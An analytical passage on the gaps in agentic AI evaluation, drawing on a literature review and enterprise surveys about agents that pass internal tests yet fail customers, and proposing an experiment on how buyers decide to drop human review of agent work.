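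### What the tests leave out

Caution is more useful if a company has good information about what can go wrong. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers from 2023 to 2025 to see what evaluations of agents measured:

| Kind of measure | Examples | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
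| Technical | Task success, accuracy, response time | 83% |
| Safety and governance | Robustness, compliance, explainability | 53% |
| Human-centered | Trust, usability, fit with existing work | 30% |
| Economic | Cost savings, return on investment | 30% |

Only 5% of the papers measured anything over an extended period, so the rest could easily miss failures that are rare or develop slowly. The researchers conclude that the industry's productivity claims are premature. Their figures support this, since 70% of the papers included no economic measure.

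The evidence that evaluations neglect safety is weaker. More papers measured safety (53%) than economic value, but a single test of robustness or explainability was enough to count, so that figure doesn't show how many papers estimated the chance or cost of a disaster. The review's breakdown by type of paper also contains an error, because it puts the technical share at 96% for academic papers and 87% for industry papers but 83% for all papers, which is lower than both.

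Companies' own tests often miss failures too. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported that half of 157 enterprises surveyed in June 2026 had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer. Only one in 20 fully trusted automated tests. In a July survey of 108 enterprises, 49% had had such a failure and 24% had had more than one, according to Renascence, a customer experience consultancy. Plumb's August figure was higher, at 61%, but this may not reflect an increase, because the surveys had different respondents and Plumb's figure covered only organizations that test before release.

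These failures were common, and many may have done little harm. The surveys therefore show that passing a test is weak evidence of reliability, but they don't measure how often agents cause disasters.

VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* also reports in its July results that the share of companies that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled in a month, while the failure rate hardly changed. Most of the increase came from companies that hadn't yet had a customer-facing failure. This is consistent with the clicking experiments, in which people who hadn't seen the bad outcome acted as if it were less likely.

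However, the companies that had experienced such a failure were the most likely to remove people from the approval process, which is the opposite of what algorithm aversion would predict. The companies may have improved their tests after the failure, but heavy use of agents could also explain both their failures and their plans. Suppose each agent that passes its tests has a 10% chance of failing a customer during the year. A company with 20 agents has an 88% chance of at least one failure, while a company with two has a 19% chance. The company with 20 agents is probably also more interested in automation. The survey can't show whether a failure changed anyone's mind, because it didn't follow the same companies before and after.

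Respondents in August were more cautious than earlier ones. At organizations that deploy autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, according to Plumb. Among people with the final say over AI purchases, the share that allowed unreviewed changes to live systems or was building towards them fell from 88% to 61%. However, VentureBeat surveyed different people each month and didn't establish why the answers changed.

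Companies do withdraw agents that disappoint them. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, a communications technology company, in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back an agent and 98% were increasing their investment in AI. A company can reasonably do both if it removes one bad agent and expects the next to be better. The survey shows that buyers respond to problems they have noticed, which can't include disasters that haven't happened yet.

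### An experiment on buyers

None of these experiments or surveys tested how a productivity figure changes the autonomy a buyer grants. An experiment could test this with people who choose software for their employers. Each participant would run a simulated company and decide whether to stop reviewing an agent's work. Stopping would save $4 a task but create a 1-in-200 chance of losing $1,000 on each task. The expected loss is $5 a task, so the company should keep the review.

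Every participant would see the same accurate figure for time saved. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to different information about failures:

- the exact probability and cost of a failure
- a trial of 20 tasks, which has a 90% chance of containing no failure
- a trial of 200 tasks that contains exactly one failure
- a trial of 20 tasks and a news story about a failure at another company

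If people grant more autonomy after the 20-task trial than after reading the odds, but not after the 200-task trial, the small sample is the likely cause. If they also grant more after the 200-task trial, they are giving too little weight to a failure they have seen.

The researchers should repeat the test with a failure chance of 1 in 2,000. The expected loss is then 50 cents, so the company should stop the review. Without this version, participants who always choose caution would seem to have good judgment. If the news story makes participants keep the review in this version, they are overreacting to it.

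The experiment could test Holmström and Milgrom's explanation by paying half the participants for time saved and the other half for the company's profit after losses. If people who know the exact odds still grant too much autonomy when paid for time saved, better information alone won't solve the problem. If 60% of one group and 40% of another made a given choice, detecting the difference would take about 100 people in each group.

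Buyers also compare a product they have tried with one they have only read about. *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices* describes two experiments in which people chose between a gamble that was described to them and one they learned about by sampling. Researchers could adapt the design by offering participants a free trial of one agent and a written failure rate for another.

Simulated losses can't reproduce the pressure of a real budget or the fear of losing a job. A large company could run a more realistic test by giving all its departments the same figures for hours saved and giving a randomly chosen half of them an estimate of expected losses from failures as well. It could then check its permission records to see whether those departments gave their agents less access to live systems than the others did.
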